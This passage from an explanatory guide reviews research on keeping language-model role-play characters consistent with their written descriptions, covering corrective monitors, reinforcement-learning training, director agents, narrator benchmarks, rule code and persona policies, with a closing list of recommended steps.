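The target was also questionable, because it came from the student's first four turns, not from the author. If the innkeeper had been chatty in her first two replies, the table would have made chattiness the monitor's target, even though the monitor also had her description. A student who begins by summing up a whole day will mention many symptoms at once, and keeping up that level while discussing one piece of homework could turn the student into a caricature. Leins and colleagues did not measure how natural the conversations were.

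Some of the benefit may come from responding to the situation rather than from choosing the right symptoms, since the specific instructions were the only text based on what the friend had just said. Comparing them with instructions that fit the situation equally well but name symptoms at random would help separate the two effects.

An author can avoid the first two problems by taking the target from the description and giving the monitor only half of the scoring questions. The innkeeper's monitor might check whether she asks for coins and asks who can vouch for a guest, while a separate rater checks her sentence length and whether she flatters anyone. If only the monitored half improves, the instructions are raising the score without making her fit her description better overall.

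Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. Each conversation needed 28 questionnaires for the student's 14 replies, plus a call to the monitor for every instruction. One judge would probably be enough in practice, since the ICC was 0.90 for a single judge and 0.97 for the average of four.

### Training for consistency

An author with access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can also use split-softmax or activation capping, which change what happens inside the model while it runs. Abdulhai and colleagues instead retrained Llama 8B with reinforcement learning, using their prompt-to-line measure as the reward. The training made the model more likely to produce lines that the judge model rated as fitting the description.

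Abdulhai and colleagues trained the model to play a partner in open conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a therapy patient. The training conversations were 10, 20, 40 or 60 lines long and totalled about 39,000 lines. The model first learned to imitate these lines through supervised training. The researchers then compared two ways of using the scores. With KTO, the model learns from a fixed set of lines marked as good or bad, while with PPO it writes new conversations and learns from their scores.

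| Role | Before training | Supervised only | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Therapy patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The paper reports that PPO reduced inconsistency by over 55%, but this figure seems to describe the rise in the consistency score for open conversation, from 0.619 to 0.981, which is an increase of 58.5%. Inconsistency, the share of lines that fail, fell from 38.1% to 1.9% in open conversation, a reduction of 95%. It fell by 97% for students and 72% for patients, so by the paper's own measure the method worked better than the reported figure suggests.

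Training with PPO slowed the simulated patients' drift but did not stop it. Before training, the share of failed lines rose from 26% in 10-line conversations to 43% in 60-line conversations. After training, it rose from 5% to 12%.

The judge that gave the rewards also gave the final scores, so these results have the same weakness as those for the specific instructions. Some of its verdicts were also poor. One patient, Alex, has severe imposter syndrome and puts all his success down to luck. When he said that one wrong move would bring everything crashing down, the judge failed the line on the grounds that fear of failure was inconsistent with self-doubt. Most readers would find the line in character. A model trained on such verdicts may learn to restate the description instead of acting on it. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of a sample of conversations supported the reported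 improvement.

They also acknowledge that the method may penalise justified change. Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind humour, admitted after several probing questions from the therapist that he was afraid of being exposed, and the judge failed that line too. An innkeeper trained this way might still refuse to trust a guest after several weeks, even though her description allows her to trust him by then. To prevent this, the judge would need to know how far the story had progressed.

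The new test conversations used existing personas, so it is unclear how well the training carries over to new descriptions. General ability hardly changed. The trained model won 22.5% of comparisons on a standard test of following instructions, against 22.9% before training. Another judge rated the trained patients at only 40% for adapting to the conversation, but there is no rating from before training.

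Generating and scoring the conversations took two to three days per role on two high-end graphics processors, and PPO took about ten hours on at least three. Supervised training took half an hour and did as well as PPO in open conversation, so it makes sense to try it first.

### Directors and narrators

A director agent changes what happens around a character without changing the character's model. If the innkeeper has become too friendly, the director can send in a guest who tries to leave without paying. Several systems for interactive drama use a director, including the one by Xu and colleagues.

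If the director writes free text, its messages become another influence on the character that the author didn't write. The director in *EMPA* (2026), a test of empathy in conversation, chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as releasing a memory, changing the pace or ending the conversation. It bases its choices on structured reports from a judge, and the software logs each choice. The director can still choose badly, but the author can look up which intervention came before a change in the character.

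Narrating is harder, because the model must also describe the world and the results of the player's actions. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* tested six models as narrators of 100 stories based on films. A program kept a list of established facts and plot rules, and other models checked each reply against that list. A story ended at the first confirmed contradiction, or when the narrator ignored what the player had done.

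When a player tried to break the story, the best narrator, GPT-5.2, kept 42% of the stories going for 20 turns. If the risk were the same at every turn, the failure rate would be about 4% per turn (0.958²⁰ ≈ 0.42). A narrator can therefore be right on nearly every turn and still contradict itself within 20 turns.

Most stories failed even with a cooperative player. GPT-4o mini lasted 46 turns on average with a cooperative player and 22 with a hostile one. In a separate test with the hostile player, a memory system reduced the share of stories that broke a plot rule from 26% to 4%, but the share in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. The researchers suggest that the memory summaries left out details of what the player had done.

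These tests covered facts and plot, not personality, but they show that moving control from a character to a narrator can give the narrator the same problem. The fact-checking seems more dependable, since human experts disputed only four of the 100 outcomes they reviewed. An author could use the same kind of check to reject a bad reply and ask for another before anyone reads it, though the benchmark did not test this.

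### Rules in program code

Some parts of a description are simple enough to write as rules. Peng and Shang (2025), in *Codifying Character Logic in Role-Playing*, had a model turn each paragraph of a character's profile into a short program. For the innkeeper, part of it might look like this:

```
if check(scene, "Is a stranger asking for a drink?"):
    if not guest_has_paid:
        add("She wants coins on the counter first.")
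```

At every turn, the software runs the program on the current scene. The language model answers the question in the first line with yes, no or unknown, and the software adds any resulting statement to the prompt for the next reply. The innkeeper's rule about coins therefore appears exactly when it applies, whether at turn 1 or turn 400. In effect, the program turns the author's text into an instruction for a specific behaviour, without the character having to drift first.

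Peng and Shang tested the method on 5,141 scenes with 83 characters from series such as *A Game of Thrones*. A judge compared each action the model wrote with what the character did in the original story. They report clear improvements over ordinary profiles, especially for small models. But the scenes were separate, so the test doesn't show how well the rules prevent drift over a long conversation. *Deriving Character Logic from Storyline as Codified Decision Trees* (2026) describes a way to build such rules from examples of what a character does in different scenes, without a written profile.

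The language model can still answer the question wrongly or ignore the statement. If a rule must never fail, the software has to control the action directly. It can keep count of coins and drinks, and reject any reply in which the innkeeper pours for a stranger who hasn't paid. Software can't enforce dry humour this way, because humour can't be counted.

Code can also control how a character develops. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) gives a character a set of possible states and rules for moving between them. The innkeeper might start as distrustful, become wary once a guest has paid on time for two weeks, and become trusting only after proof of who unbolted the door. A friendly chat would not change the innkeeper's state. In *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026), writers set a character's state for each stage of the plot and said this gave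 them more control than revising through a chat. Their opinions don't show whether the finished characters stayed closer to their descriptions.

### A policy that never reads the conversation

Game developers need hundreds of background characters who act differently and react within milliseconds. Hong (2026), in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, trained one small neural network, called a policy, to choose actions for all of them. An embedding model converts each character's description into numbers once. The policy uses these numbers, along with the time of day and the character's needs and surroundings, to pick one of 20 actions, such as eating quickly or resting alone.

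The training rewarded characters for meeting their needs, but also for behaving in a way that could be traced back to their description. A second network turned each character's sequence of actions into an embedding. With s for the similarity between that embedding and a description, the penalty was:

loss = −ln( exp(s_own / 0.07) / Σ exp(s_i / 0.07) )

Suppose there are two characters' descriptions, and one character's actions have a similarity of 0.80 to its own description and 0.66 to the other. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities are equal, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69.

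When Hong removed this term, the characters' task reward rose from 104 to 118, but their behaviour no longer showed which description each had been given. Software picked the right one of 60 unfamiliar descriptions 17% of the time with the term and 1.7% of the time without it, which is no better than chance. An author who checks only whether characters complete their tasks would have preferred the version without the term.

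To test whether routines last, Hong ran eight characters with four different personas for 30 minutes in a commercial game engine. One persona rested in every minute. Another mostly worked in 17 of the 30 minutes, a third mostly socialised in 15, and the fourth split its time about evenly between socialising and work. Hong did only one run and chose personas whose activities differed as much as possible. Each character made between 119 and 291 decisions. A training episode had 128, so some characters ran no longer than the policy had in training.

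The policy stays steady largely because it receives no transcript, so no text builds up that could outweigh the description or give the character something to imitate. But it can't produce dialogue, so an innkeeper controlled this way would still need a language model to speak.

A character's surroundings could also override its personality. In a test with 64 characters, the policy gave leisure 34% of its preference and study 29%, but leisure made up 0% of the activities the characters completed and study 4%. Places were full or out of reach, so the engine sent the characters elsewhere, and resting rose from 3% of the policy's preference to 48% of completed activities.

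Thirty people read lists of the characters' actions and chose the right description out of two 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Hong also tried 50 descriptions based on other games or written from scratch. At least two of the character's three most frequent actions fitted the description for 22 of them, and none of the three did for seven others. Some descriptions failed because no available action could express a trait such as protectiveness.

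### Stiffness and other costs

*Agentic Persona Control and Task State Tracking for Realistic User Simulation* (Karthikeyan, 2025) shows how control can make a character rigid. GPT-4o played 20 restaurant guests, each with three different orders. In some versions, a separate agent set the guest's mood and way of ordering before each message, and another kept track of the order. The paper measures persona adherence as the share of four features, such as mood, that matched the guest's description. It also gives a variation score, which is highest when about a fifth of the guest's mood and style settings change from one message to the next.

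| Version | Persona adherence | Variation | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for everything | 0.589 | 0.218 | 5.1 |
| With an agent for mood and style | 0.661 | 0.000 | 16.9 |
| With agents for mood, style and the order | 0.706 | 0.839 | 23.2 |

With only the mood agent, the settings never changed, and a frustrated guest stayed frustrated whatever the waiter did. Once that agent also received information about the order's progress, the mood could change with events. Part of the higher adherence may come from better tracking of the order, because one of the four features was whether the guest knew that the order was complete. Compared with the single prompt, the full system took more than four times as long to reply and used more than twice as many tokens.

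A program can vary a character's behaviour in a controlled way. Language models are bad at following exact odds, so Peng and Shang have the code make the random choice. If the innkeeper should joke in one reply out of ten, the software can draw a number from one to ten before each reply and ask the model for a joke only when it draws a one. Her jokes will then be as frequent in the fourth week as on the first night, but they may come at odd moments unless a rule also checks the scene.

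Repeating the description takes very little computation by comparison. By turn 40 of the inn scene, another copy of the innkeeper's 120-token prompt would lengthen her context by less than 4%. How repetition affects spontaneity is unknown, because researchers have measured whether characters keep their traits but not whether readers tire of them.

### Where to start

These steps run roughly from cheap to expensive, and an author can stop as soon as the character is good enough.

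1. **Measure a run without any help.** Rate each block of a few turns separately against the description, since cumulative ratings hide drift. Then try another model, since some drifted far less than others in the earlier ADHD experiment.
2. **Check the speaker labels.** Giving each agent its own labelled history removed all the role swaps that human readers had found in Luo and Laban's conversations, though it did little for gradual drift.
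3. **Repeat the full description on a fixed schedule.** This slowed the later decline by 35% with only three repetitions. Start within the first few turns, because much of the loss came before turn 8, and repeat it often, because the effect faded within a few turns.
4. **Put firm rules into code.** Payments, secrets and conditions for a change of heart are good candidates. The case for this rests on how the software works and on tests with single scenes, so rerun the long scene to see whether it helps.
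5. **Add specific corrections if the character still drifts.** They slowed the later decline by 87%, but the test favoured them. Take the target from the description, keep some of the scoring questions from the monitor, and have people read the result for stiffness.
6. **Train a model only for a role that many conversations will use.** PPO cut failed lines by 72% to 97% according to the judge that trained it. Start with supervised training, and test the result on new descriptions with a different judge.
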